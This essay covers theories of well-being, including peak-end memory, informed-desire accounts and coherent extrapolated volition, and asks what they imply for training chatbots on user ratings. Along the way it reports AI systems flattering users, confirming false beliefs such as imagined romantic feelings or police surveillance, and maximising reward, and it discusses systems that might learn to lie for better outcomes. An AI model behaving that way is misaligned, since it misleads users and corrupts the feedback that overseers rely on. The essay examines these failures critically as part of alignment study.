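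This may be an advantage of comparisons over thumbs-up ratings, but only for differences that a rater can see on the screen. Two pieces of career advice may look equally sensible but affect the next few years of someone's life very differently.

Whether a later judgment is better depends on what the person has learned in the meantime. Someone who learns a single new fact, such as that a television lacks a feature, can correct their first rating. To judge a long stretch of life, a person has to summarise it, and the summary can be wrong even if every fact is available.

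Suppose someone takes a chatbot's advice to accept a job, scores each of the first eleven months at +2, and then scores the twelfth at −6. The sum is +16, but the last month is also the worst, so the peak-end score is −6. If the peak-end rule applied over a year, which the pain experiments did not test, the person would rate mostly good advice very badly. A month earlier, the same rule would have given a score of +2.

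Kahneman and colleagues consider the students' choice a mistake. They argue that nobody would have kept a hand in the slowly warming water if offered a towel after 60 seconds, and the students named no advantage that made the extra pain worthwhile. Most also misjudged which trial had hurt more. This last finding is slightly weaker evidence because the researchers asked about it after the students had chosen, and some may have been trying to justify their choice.

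The same pattern creates a problem for informed consent in medicine. Few patients would agree in advance to extra pain that only improved their memory of a procedure. But patients who had been through the procedure both with and without the extra pain would generally prefer to repeat the longer version, and people usually treat first-hand experience as better information than a description. The 1993 paper leaves open which preference doctors should follow.

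### Objections to counting only feelings

Summing moments assumes that only feelings matter, but someone could reasonably value a good memory enough to accept some extra discomfort for it. The theory can count part of that value, because remembering is also an experience. The 1997 paper gives the example of a safari in Kenya followed by evenings of showing slides and telling stories, all of which count towards the total. If a patient dreads the next colonoscopy for months, the dread belongs in the sum too, and a gentler ending could then reduce total suffering. Whether the patient's preference counts as a mistake therefore depends on when the researcher stops counting.

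People also care about achievements that aren't pleasant to work towards. A researcher may prefer ten frustrating years that end in a proof to ten comfortable years without one, even if the satisfaction of finishing doesn't make up for the frustration. A training signal that perfectly measured the researcher's moment-by-moment feelings would still reward an assistant that talked them into giving up.

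The conflict is sharper when a chatbot encourages a false belief. Some users came to believe, with Claude's encouragement, that a romantic interest had hidden feelings for them. Such a user might enjoy every conversation, remember them all fondly and return each day. The chatbot would score well on every measure until something went wrong, and might always do so if the user never found out the truth. Someone who still objects to the deception must think that a good life depends on more than good feelings, for example on what the person would want if they knew the facts.

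Kahneman and colleagues say their theory applies only where "a separate value judgment" makes experienced utility a relevant standard, and that this covers some human outcomes but not all. The standard is fairly easy to justify for a painful medical procedure, since most people want less pain if nothing else is at stake, but it is harder to justify for advice about a marriage or a career.

They also don't argue for paternalism. Their experiments undermine the argument that we should leave people alone because they know what is good for them, but they think the value of freedom and the risk that those with power over others will abuse it are better reasons for restraint. An AI company that overrode its users' ratings to maximise their momentary happiness would face both objections. It would also be making the value judgment for its users, when it could ask them whether they want comfort, progress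 on a hard project or the truth about someone who doesn't love them.

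## What a fully informed adviser would want for you

Someone who wants to know the truth about a person who doesn't love them wants something other than to feel better. Full-information theories can make sense of this desire because they hold that a person's good is what that person would want if fully informed and rational.

Philosophers developed theories based on a fully informed adviser partly because people can get exactly what they want and be no better off. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Conversely, someone who has never tasted pineapple may not want it but still benefit from eating it, because they would love the taste.

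### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave an early version of this idea in *The Methods of Ethics*. In a passage that Sobel quotes, Sidgwick says the desirable is what a person would desire if they thought they could get it by their own action and had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. Most people expecting a baby know they will sleep badly, so their intellectual forecast may be accurate, but an emotional forecast would include how the fourth bad night in a row feels.

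Richard Brandt, an American philosopher, turned the idea into a procedure in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (Velleman, 1988) describes the procedure, which Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, although it needs no therapist. The person gathers the accepted science of their time, other facts supported by publicly available evidence, and the principles of logic. They then repeatedly and vividly bring to mind all of this information that would change what they want. Brandt called a desire that survives this process rational, and he proposed that "good" should mean "rational to desire" in this sense.

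Suppose someone refuses to fly after seeing a plane crash on the news, then thinks through the accident statistics each time they plan a trip. If the fear fades, it fails Brandt's test, but if they still want to go by train because they like looking out of the window, that desire passes. Brandt described the process as value-free because nobody tells the person what they ought to want. But because the test uses the science of the day, a desire can pass it and still rest on a mistake nobody has discovered yet.

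Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, removed that restriction. He defines what is good for a person, whom he calls A, in three steps:

1. Give A unlimited powers of reasoning and imagination, and full knowledge of A's body, mind, circumstances and history. Call the result A+.
2. Ask A+ what he would want himself to want, or to seek, if he were back in A's actual condition.
3. Whatever would satisfy those wishes is good for A.

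His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk because it is familiar. Lonnie is dehydrated, which people often cannot tell from how they feel. Milk would upset his stomach and worsen the dehydration, while clear fluids would soon make him feel better and even ease his homesickness. Lonnie-Plus, his informed self, knows all this and how distasteful Lonnie would find the fluids. Lonnie-Plus would therefore want Lonnie to want clear fluids, or at least to act as if he did.

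Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie, not for himself, because becoming fully informed changes a person's needs. A leaflet about dehydration could help Lonnie, who is ignorant and ill, but Lonnie-Plus already knows everything in it. If the standard were what Lonnie-Plus wants for himself, information would never be good for anybody.

The adviser is also only a way of finding out what is good for someone. Railton holds that facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and surroundings make clear fluids good for him, and that these facts explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. He compares this to radioactive decay, where a perfectly informed physicist would put the chance of some event at one in five because that is the actual chance, and her opinion does not determine it.

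Railton expects an informed self's wishes to match fairly closely what makes a person physically and mentally well. On his account, a person's reflective and long-term interests usually agree, but he doesn't define one as the other. The informed self might still choose ten frustrating years that end in a proof, even if that choice would be a mistake judged by the sum of momentary feelings. Railton also accepts the awkward results that several ways of living may be equally good for one person, and that some people's good may include things others find repulsive. He would rather call a cruel wish morally bad than insist that it could never be part of anyone's good.

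### How Lonnie learns without an adviser

Nobody has a Lonnie-Plus to consult, so Railton describes how people can come to want what is good for them by trial and error. Lonnie drinks the milk and feels worse, without knowing why. Still craving something familiar, he sees a sign for 7-Up in a shop window and drinks two lukewarm bottles. His mood improves within hours, he drinks more that night, and by morning he feels much better. After several trips he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad, though he may never learn that he was dehydrated.

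Training an assistant on feedback resembles this process, because rewards can shape behaviour without anybody understanding why it works. The training can also fail for the same reasons. Railton says this kind of learning becomes less reliable as the link between a want and its results becomes more indirect, and that people can live a normal life without ever recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Lonnie found out by the next morning whether his choice had helped, but someone who follows career advice may wait years, and many other things will have happened to them by then.

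Railton draws qualified predictions from this, though he says he is in no position to confirm them. Other things being equal, people should judge their own interests better than outsiders do. People should also agree most about what is desirable where they are alike and can learn by trial and error without specialist knowledge. If he is right, a user's rating of a reply's tone or a choice of recipe should be worth more than a stranger's. The stranger may do better on matters the user cannot detect, such as dehydration or a funder's budget limit.

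### One fact, many presentations

Velleman's objection to Brandt is that the same fact can change someone's desires or leave them alone, depending on how they represent it. For example, a patient might accept an operation after thinking "ninety in a hundred survive" and refuse it after thinking "ten in a hundred die". Both thoughts are accurate and state the same fact, and the patient can repeat either one vividly. If informed desire depends on which one they dwell on, Brandt's procedure gives no single answer about what the patient would want.

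Sobel's 2009 paper suggests a reply, although he wrote it to answer Enoch. In his view, the information is meant to give a person an accurate sense of what an option would be like, so the more accurate presentation is better. He compares this to a careful ice-cream tasting, where the organisers have people cleanse their palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order. The organisers can justify these rules without knowing which flavour anybody prefers.

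This also helps with some choices less simple than ice cream. For example, Sobel's standard favours showing people the records of Kahneman and colleagues' two cold-water trials side by side, because that makes the extra pain in the long one obvious. The surgery case is harder, because a 10% risk of death isn't like anything to live through and neither wording leaves anything out. Perhaps neither choice is then better for the patient, which would fit Railton's view that options can tie. But then the theory wouldn't settle decisions about surgery, which would make it less useful than it first appeared.

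### Lives that no one person can compare

Sobel himself attacked these theories in 1994, and Connie Rosati did so a year later. Their shared argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To speak for a person, the adviser must know what each life open to that person would be like to live.
2. Some lives make full sense only to someone with a particular character or history.
3. That character or history prevents the adviser from fully grasping other lives.
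4. So no single adviser can grasp all of the lives and rank them.

Sobel's example is a first kiss. An adviser who has already experienced many possible first kisses can't experience the next one the way someone who has never kissed anyone would.

Norlin (1995) reviews Rosati's article and illustrates its version of the argument with a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness". Choosing either life means cultivating certain sensibilities or killing them off, whereas choosing between licorice and peach ice cream leaves a person's tastes unchanged. An adviser who could fully appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that they would have no stable personality on which to base a preference.

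The adviser might instead live each life in turn, forget it before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But nobody has ever been in that condition, and it is unclear why wishes formed in it should guide an ordinary person. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's objection that people come to value things as they do largely because of the limits these theories remove. For example, people care about what they do with their lives partly because they have only one.

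Norlin gives the best reply to Rosati. He argues that she shows such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. Her arguments also apply only to theories in which the adviser knows everything about the options. A theory could instead ask what people would want if they knew everything they are *capable* of knowing, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept such a theory. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) has a similar standard, "ordinary optimal conditions", in which people are free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to them.

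Railton has a different reply. We can often say how a small change in belief would change someone's desires. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change in belief might be a long series of small ones, so the same kind of knowledge could tell us what A+ would want. Railton admits that this depends on a big assumption, that the order of the changes makes no difference, and with first kisses the order clearly does matter.

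The limited version therefore looks like the one to keep. It can establish what an obtuse person would want after learning everything they can take in, but not whether the sympathetic life would be better for them all things considered. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) concluded that the approach was "unworkable". By 2009 he considered informed-desire accounts the most plausible available, though he still thought they faced serious objections.

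### The adviser's authority

Even if such an adviser existed, people could ask why its wishes should matter to them. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains why many philosophers tie a person's good to their motivations. He asks why I should take an interest in my good if it need not connect with anything that moves me. An informed adviser was meant to provide that connection, but its motivations may not be mine.

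Norlin reports Rosati's example of a person who freely points out their friends' faults. The adviser has to empathise with the friends to understand how much discomfort this causes, and so may want the person to be gentler. A person without empathy might not be moved at all by what the adviser wants. Norlin compares them to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of themselves wants them to order chocolate pie.

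Railton answers that people already treat informed wishes as relevant when they doubt a desire. Someone unsure whether they should want something would be reassured to learn that they would still want it if they knew all the facts, and more doubtful if they learned the opposite. The desire may survive that news, but the news would still count against acting on it. Sobel adds that people accept this kind of guidance all the time. Travellers ask locals which restaurants are good, and parents tell children to try a food because they might like it. People don't find such advice alien just because they don't yet have the desire it would lead to.

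Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that a person's motivations include ideals about what kind of person to be. A blunt friend who wishes they were kinder already has a reason to listen to the empathetic adviser. Rosati's objection still stands for someone without that wish. Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, similarly holds that the standard for judging a person's life must not be completely alien to their own goals. David Enoch, quoted by Sobel, describes Noggle as giving priority to the desires people identify with more strongly. A thumbs-up does not show whether the person identifies with the desire behind it or is ashamed of it.

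Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that an informed self cannot want a person to want something that it would be irrational for them to want. What the informed self can reasonably wish for a person therefore also depends on what it could reliably communicate to them. If Lonnie has good reason to think that milk settles his stomach, and nothing suggests otherwise, it would be odd to want him to crave mineral water unless someone had first told him, in a way he could believe, that he is dehydrated.

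Norlin considers it an empirical question whether real people would care what their adviser wanted. Ibrahim and colleagues' proposed warning about agreeable chatbots would test a small part of that question.

### Why improve on actual desires at all

David Enoch's 2005 paper, *Why Idealize?*, challenges the appeal to idealized desires. If desires determine what is good for people, he asks, why not use the desires they already have? Sobel explains the argument with Enoch's example of a watch. People replace a watch's battery because they want it to show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct, and replacing the battery would be pointless.

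Enoch concludes that improving people's desires makes sense if there is already a right answer about what is good for them, because informed desires then only help to detect it. Philosophers who think that desires create the answer have a good reason to use actual desires, but these give bad results, as in the case of the woman who wants to marry her sweetheart. If these philosophers added information just to get better results, they would be fitting the theory to conclusions they had already reached.

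Sobel agrees that the information helps people get something right, but he thinks it is what the option would be like, not whether the option is good. The ice-cream tasters have to get the taste right, and then their liking settles which flavour is their favourite. A desire that rests on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the option as it is. The woman wanted a happy marriage to a man who was right for her, which marrying her sweetheart would not have given her. Enoch was not persuaded and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. He had already conceded that his objection spares theorists who openly propose to revise ordinary ideas of value, and Sobel says that many of them do.

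Railton's version may not need Sobel's defence, because Railton holds that facts about Lonnie make the fluids good for him, whatever anyone wants. This comes close to saying that informed desires only detect what is good, although the facts they detect are ordinary ones about Lonnie's body and mind. A LessWrong forum contributor, in *Against utilitarianism*, was unsure how much this kind of objection matters for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal to ask what humanity as a whole would want if it knew more.

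The dispute matters for AI developers, who also try to improve on people's first reactions. Sobel's argument supports giving raters a more accurate understanding of what will happen if the user follows each answer, but not choosing raters for their refined taste or moral seriousness. Those qualities can change what people prefer without helping them understand the options more accurately.

### Ratings held against the standard

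Railton's theory ranks the things a person might want. We can apply it to preference feedback, which ranks answers, by asking which answer a person's informed self would want them to receive. A rating could stand in for the informed self's judgment if the rater met five conditions.

| Condition | Paid rater | Thumbs-up from the user | Hindsight rating from the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant facts | Those they can check in the time allowed | Their own situation, but often not whether the answer is true | How the chosen option turned out, but not the others |
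| Vivid grasp of the facts | Weak, since the situation is a stranger's | Strong for the present, weak for later consequences | Strong for one outcome, though memory may distort it |
| Sound reasoning | Instructions and time help, but false arguments can still win | Nobody checks it | Nobody checks it, and hindsight bias may distort it |
| Concern for the actual person | Depends on the instructions | Yes, as they feel at that moment | Yes, but as the person they have since become |
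| Knowledge of the actual person | Only what the prompt reveals | The best of the three at the time of the answer | Better still, with blind spots |

No kind of rating meets all five. A paid specialist may know the relevant facts without knowing the user, and users usually know themselves better than they know those facts. A developer could combine the two by having a specialist check the answer and showing the user the result before asking for a rating. The user in the grant example could then rate the compliment knowing that the budget was over the limit.

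Even a generous, well-informed rater can easily misjudge what is good for the person asking. Imagine a nurse rating two answers to Lonnie's question about what to drink. She may prefer a terse answer full of clinical terms because it is accurate and she can read it quickly. She would then be choosing what an informed person wants for herself. Railton avoids this mistake by asking what Lonnie-Plus wants for Lonnie. Instructions can move raters towards the asker's position. Anthropic's crowd-workers, for instance, had to imagine that they had written the requests themselves, but they had to invent whatever the requests left out.

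People who rate with hindsight can make the same mistake about their own past. Someone who has recovered from a breakup may give the highest rating to the bluntest reply, which they can now appreciate. On the night they asked, they might have closed the app after the first sentence. Railton asks what would have been good for them in the condition they were in, including how much they could take in.

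A simulated hindsight rating, as in *RLHS*, can draw on facts that no real customer would learn, such as the features of the dishwasher they did not buy. But the simulator has only the information about the customer that its prompt contains, and a simulated customer gives no first-hand evidence of what living with the purchase is like.

Filling one gap can also change what the developer wants to measure, which Railton calls the measurement problem. Giving people enough information to find their objective interests may change their psychology, and even asking about their preferences tends to affect the answers. One participant in the study by Gebreegziabher and colleagues began to discount the chatbot's praise because the surveys kept asking about it. That person's later ratings may have been wiser, but they no longer showed how someone would react without the surveys. Railton does not think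 such effects justify doubting that people have real interests, but he concludes that researchers need a theory of the interference and should be careful about claims that ignore it.

### Missing facts and missing lives

Critics of immediate ratings often say that raters do not know enough. This can mean that raters lack facts, or that they have never lived the way an answer might lead them to live. A developer can do much more about the lack of facts.

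Lonnie, the grant applicant who doesn't know the funder's limit, and the customer who thinks the cheapest television plays 3D films each lack a fact. Somebody could supply it, and they would probably revise their ratings at once without becoming different kinds of people. Some missing facts are harder to supply. The Claude users who thought the police were watching them might have rejected any correction, but full-information theory at least explains why their satisfaction doesn't settle whether the conversations served their interests.

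Suppose a thirty-year-old asks an assistant whether to join a strict religious community. Facts alone would not settle the question. The person can learn the daily timetable, the rules and how many members leave, but has never experienced prayer as a believer does or seen their old life from inside the community. Either choice would also change what they care about.

Suppose one assistant persuades a hundred such people to join and another persuades a hundred similar people not to. Five years later, both groups give the advice an average of 4.5 out of 5. Everyone has seen how their choice turned out, and it may be that nobody is mistaken about anything. But we can't tell from the ratings which assistant gave better advice, because each group judges by values that its own choice helped to form. A randomised trial could compare the groups' health, income and depression scores, which would be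 evidence about their long-term interests. We would still have to decide how much weight to give those measures against faith or independence, and the two groups would probably weigh them differently.

People who joined and then left know something of both lives, but they experienced them in only one order, and Sobel's example of first kisses suggests that the order can matter. They also left for a reason, so their views may differ from those of members who stayed. Collecting ratings later, or from more people, would add information, but none of the ratings would come from someone who can weigh both lives from the position of the person who asked.

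This limits what developers can claim for better ratings. Checked facts, more time and hindsight can show that a user misunderstood an option. But if the user understood the option and choosing it would change what they value, a higher rating afterwards mostly shows that they have settled into the life they chose. An assistant trained on such ratings could score well by confidently pushing people towards either option.

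Testimony offers some help. Railton expects people with similar constitutions and circumstances to have similar interests, and notes that culture lets people learn from many other lives, though it can also teach them to want things that are bad for them. The thirty-year-old could talk to members and former members with similar temperaments, much as Sobel's travellers ask the locals about restaurants. They might also stay in the community for a month, which would give them some of the emotional forecast that Sidgwick had in mind. Other choices do not allow a trial. Somebody deciding whether to have a child can look after a friend's baby for a weekend, but that will teach them little about being a parent.

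## Coherent extrapolated volition

Full-information theories give each person their own adviser. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed something similar for humanity as a whole. He suggested that an AI system so powerful that its programmers might not be able to correct it afterwards should predict what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and act where those wishes agree.

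Yudkowsky had already rejected users' approval as a goal. He warned that an AI built around a "reward button", which users press when the AI pleases them, might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its own reward. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings learns from a similar signal but is far less powerful than the AI he described.

### Fred and the two boxes

Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses wrongly and asks for box A, but his friend knows that the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B. The friend could tell Fred, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond or let him learn from his mistake. But a friend who simply hands over box A has not helped him. Yudkowsky describes the problem in four ways:

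1. Fred will be disappointed by box A and would have been happier with box B.
2. He will predictably look back and wish he had chosen box B.
3. He wanted the box with the diamond, and asked for box A only because he guessed that it was the one.
4. If he had known where the diamond was, he would have chosen box B.

The first description is about how Fred feels, the second predicts his hindsight rating, and the fourth matches a full-information theory. All four agree here because Fred will open the box. They disagree about the Claude users who wrongly believed the police were watching them. Most of those users expressed no regret, so only the fourth description clearly explains what was wrong with confirming their belief.

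The third description assumes that we can tell what someone wants for its own sake. A commenter in the forum discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* imagines people who value blue boxes because their ancestors could trade them for food. These people might not be able to say whether they want the boxes themselves or the food. Someone who enjoys feeling understood by a chatbot could also be unsure whether they want that feeling or a friend who understands them.

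Yudkowsky uses three measures of how far we can trust a prediction of what someone would want:

- Spread is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is. If someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, no amount of analysis may give a firmer answer.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. A person is muddled if they would not want a banana once they had one, but would complain if they did not get one.
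- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now. They would readily agree with a short-distance wish. They would need long education and argument to accept a medium-distance one, and would find a long-distance one incomprehensible.

The grant applicant's wish to hear about the budget limit is short-distance, because a single sentence would probably persuade them. A wish to leave academic research might be medium-distance.

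Yudkowsky thinks that people helping one another should not go far beyond what the other person currently wants, because we are bad at predicting what a friend would want on reflection and too inclined to interfere for the friend's own good. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept the friend's decision. Yudkowsky thinks a powerful AI system needs different precautions, because granting a dangerous wish on request could amount to murder. But his rule for friends seems to apply to the staff of an AI company when they decide what users "really" want, since the staff are people.

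### What the formula adds

Yudkowsky's formula changes people in four ways before asking what they want:

- If we "knew more", we would correct mistakes like Fred's.
- If we "thought faster", we would see better plans. Someone who wants to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would find a simpler way after another week's thought. Yudkowsky uses the phrase to cover thinking more intelligently as well.
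- If we "were more the people we wished we were", we would lose desires that we reject. Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says it is to protect others, but his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred, he would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition.
- If we "had grown up farther together", we would have argued with and learned from one another. Yudkowsky does not want to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

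The first two changes resemble what Railton does to Lonnie. The third uses people's own ideals, as Beaulieu's reply to Rosati did. The fourth has no counterpart in a theory about one person's good.

The word "coherent" means that the system should act only on the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that form a consistent whole, and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. Yudkowsky later explained, in a remark quoted in LessWrong's *coherent extrapolated volition*, that he was not claiming that anyone's extrapolated wishes are consistent as a whole.

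Agreement also depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are. Yudkowsky says a strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. For example, if each person in the minority counted for 7 and each in the majority for 1, the minority would win by 70 to 60. Preference feedback usually records only wins and losses, so it doesn't capture strength or clarity.

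He also proposed that warnings should count for more than instructions. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we cannot understand. That probably justifies stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes, but it may not justify urging people to fill their lives with cheesecake.

### Why it is a starting procedure

Yudkowsky called coherent extrapolated volition an "initial dynamic", a first procedure meant mainly to work out what procedure people would want instead, not a permanent government of the world. People might want a constitution, a different AI system or no such system at all. He also came to see his own rules about the strength of agreement as guesses that could make the first design too hard to replace.

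A machine given only a list of values has no way to correct the list's omissions. Yudkowsky imagines human psychology as a sum of perhaps 245 components and a programmer who writes ten of them into a machine. Even if the programmer copied those ten perfectly, the machine would ignore the other 235. It might take away people's liberty to protect them from harm, because the programmer had left liberty off the list.

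Programmers may also be wrong about morality without knowing it. Yudkowsky asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were building such a system and sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He would tell them to consider what they and everybody else would think if they knew more, rather than write down their own principles. He then takes the same advice himself, since the terrorists would presumably want him to.

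He starts with a collective procedure for a similar reason. If the system gave each person their own extrapolated wish, nobody could later change the rules for how those wishes interact, whereas a collective procedure could still hand control to individuals. He gives the example of a six-month-old, whose mind may contain no wish to grow into a normal adult. A system that followed only the infant's own volition might turn it into something else.

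Yudkowsky expected the system to do fairly little, such as giving emergency help that most people's extrapolated wishes agree on, and to leave later decisions to humanity. In his view, if the wishes proved too chaotic to predict, a young system should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess.

### Who may reject the answer

The programmers could review the predicted result before letting the system act, or appoint someone tolerant to review it. Yudkowsky calls this person the Last Judge, who would see the outcome and answer only yes or no. He was reluctant to rely on this veto because people tend to recoil from moral progress as well as from disaster, so a judge might reject a better future for being strange. The America of 2000 would have horrified many Americans of 1800, and interracial marriage would have disgusted even most abolitionists.

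Doing without a judge is also dangerous. Yudkowsky's general safety rule is to trust nothing until it has worked better than you do, and he left open whether a sound design would need a Last Judge. He allowed the programmers to shut the system down and abandon the project, but not to keep adjusting a running system until it reached conclusions they liked.

If the first design failed, Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts. Picking one of three results gives the programmers log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits of influence over the future, compared with four bits for picking one of sixteen. The more designs they try, the more the final answer depends on their taste.

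AI companies face a milder version of this choice whenever they decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's managers misjudged the April 2025 update, but it was a finished product that they could withdraw within days. A Last Judge would have to approve a future they might not understand, with no chance to withdraw it later.

### A target for a second AI system

Yudkowsky's proposal reached a wider audience through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom argues that we may not know what we truly want and that our present guess is probably badly flawed. He therefore suggests leaving part of the work of choosing values to the superintelligence, an approach he calls indirect normativity. In a review of the book, Häggström (2014) writes that Bostrom seemed most inclined to endorse coherent extrapolated volition among such methods, though only tentatively.

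Bostrom's argument relies on the superintelligence being better than people at cognitive work. That would clearly help with Fred's boxes, but it is less clear that intelligence settles which of two changes in a person's values would be an improvement. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of preference change. When people learn facts or reason better, their new preferences are better informed. When they drift into new values, deliberately adopt them or adapt to an oppressive situation, their new preferences need not be more informed or rational.

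Yudkowsky later became more cautious about timing. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, which sets out his later view, describes the proposal as the ideal thing to do with an autonomous superintelligence if its builders could reliably give it a very complicated goal. Because that condition is hard to meet, the page advises against attempting the proposal with the first such system, which should do limited tasks instead. Coherent extrapolated volition might then be a goal that everyone on a project could accept for the second.

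### Agreement, membership and method

Extrapolated wishes may never converge. Yudkowsky expected better knowledge and reasoning to remove many disagreements, and thought that goodwill would add up while hatreds would cancel out. His only evidence was examples such as Gandhi and Martin Luther King, and he accepted that the system might find nothing that humanity wants.

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, replies that people can accept the same outcome without agreeing about everything. Two people who each want an apple have no conflict if there are two apples. More resources can settle many disputes like this, but not disputes about how other people live. Someone who objects to cruelty anywhere would not be satisfied by a large private territory free of cruelty.

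The programmers also decide whose wishes count. Yudkowsky would begin with the people now alive and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees. Anyone left out at the start depends on the goodwill of those included. He also took seriously the possibility that 80% of people would remain selfish after extrapolation and vote to exclude the other 20%. A questioner wanted inalienable rights built in to prevent this. Yudkowsky replied that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that imposing them would amount to taking over the world.

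This is consistent, but it leaves the minority with little protection except an off switch that someone else controls. Someone who believes torture is wrong whatever anyone thinks has no reason to accept a procedure that could permit it. Yudkowsky says he would refuse to help with some things even if people coherently wanted them.

A third difficulty is choosing how to idealise people. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists more knowledge, consideration of more arguments, and greater reflectivity, meaning self-knowledge and perhaps self-control. It notes that self-control raises the question of which parts of a person should govern the others. The result can also depend on which change comes first, and the formula allows either order. Suppose someone wants sympathy from a chatbot but wishes they did not need it. If we first make them as tough as they wish to be,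 the need disappears. If we first give them more self-knowledge, they may decide that their wish to be tough came from a harsh parent, and keep the need.

Yudkowsky knew that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different stable results, and he was willing to accept this as long as people ended up somewhere good to live. But the programmers' choice of definition would then partly determine the result, even though the procedure was meant to spare them from choosing humanity's values.

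### The comparison with ratings

Coherent extrapolated volition and preference feedback both turn human wishes into a goal for a machine, but they draw on different people, or different versions of people, and produce different evidence.

| | Preference feedback | Coherent extrapolated volition |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Some paid raters and users | Everyone alive, as the system predicts they would become |
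| What they know | What they already know or can check before answering | Much more, after simulated thought and argument with others |
| Distance from present wishes | Almost none | Short or medium, with distant selves used mainly for warnings |
| When people disagree | Developers usually fit one reward model to all the votes | The system leaves the matter open |
| Who can check the result | Other raters, users, researchers and the press | Perhaps one judge, who can only say yes or no |

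Critics can therefore accuse developers who train on ratings of giving up on finding out what people would want. Kazeev and Phan (2026) make a version of this complaint in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, arguing that people say they want accurate and honest AI systems but in the moment reward answers that feel right to them. Training on ratings then teaches a model to give answers that feel right at the expense of accuracy and honesty. In Yudkowsky's example, this amounts to recording Fred's request for box A and training the assistant to hand over more boxes like it.

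The phrase "gave up" is historically misleading. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace RLHF to methods for teaching machines to perform control tasks, where the trainer wanted a particular behaviour and nobody was trying to extrapolate anyone's values. They also dispute that raters simply report what they want. A rater who judges whether an answer follows instructions or is harmful applies a standard. On this reading, ratings are evidence about what makes a good assistant, and RLHF is a reasonable way to learn that within narrow tasks.

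Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would hold a general assistant to an explicit standard. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about a person's values, would help them make an informed choice without pretending to know the best option when the choice is hard, and might try to dissuade someone from acting in anger. They prefer this standard to coherent extrapolated volition partly because they see no clear way to build a working system from coherent extrapolated volition. Society would still have to decide what a good assistant is, but people can argue about that openly without first predicting what everyone would think after decades of reflection.

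The practical reply to the complaint is that developers can collect ratings today, look for errors and change the training, or withdraw a model as OpenAI did. Yudkowsky describes the ideal he wants to approximate as giving people new knowledge, letting them think for a year and seeing what they believe after another fifty years of growing up. His essay, which includes the warning "Don't try this at home," explains what a system should compute but not how to compute it.

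Even a correct extrapolation might be hard to recognise. Yudkowsky thought the system should not argue with people or show its reasoning, because people ought to develop their own philosophies. By contrast, a user who dislikes a chatbot's answer can ask for its reasons and look for mistakes.

But developers can correct only the errors that somebody detects, and most of the people whose delusions Claude confirmed had no complaint. Extrapolation is meant to cover such cases because it uses facts that the person lacks. Developers can get some of this benefit without a superintelligence by giving raters a missing fact before they rate. This extrapolates the raters' judgment by only one fact, a small enough step that they can confirm the result themselves.

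### Requirements that no wish can override

Kazeev and Phan, writing in June 2026 for a workshop on how AI systems should serve people with differing values, propose that developers set a fixed minimum, which they call a floor, rather than wait for a theory of idealised wishes. The system's objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's actual problem, but it must stay accurate, honest and lawful. Above the floor, it can adapt to a user's culture and to reasonable differences in values, such as how much weight to give family or independence.

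They choose these requirements because developers can check each one against something other than approval. Forecasting scores can test accuracy, later results can test competence, and consistency checks can compare a model's expressed confidence with its internal probabilities. Their standard for lawfulness is whether a system undermines predictable and impartial rules, so they do not require it to carry out every lawful request.

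The limits matter most when a lie would help. Overstating a treatment's benefits may make a patient more likely to complete it, and inflated encouragement may get someone through marathon training. A system trained only on outcomes could learn to tell such lies, and the patient might still give it a high hindsight rating. Kazeev and Phan therefore treat honesty as a constraint that the system cannot trade for a better result. The system may help write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If no answer satisfies all the limits, it can decline.

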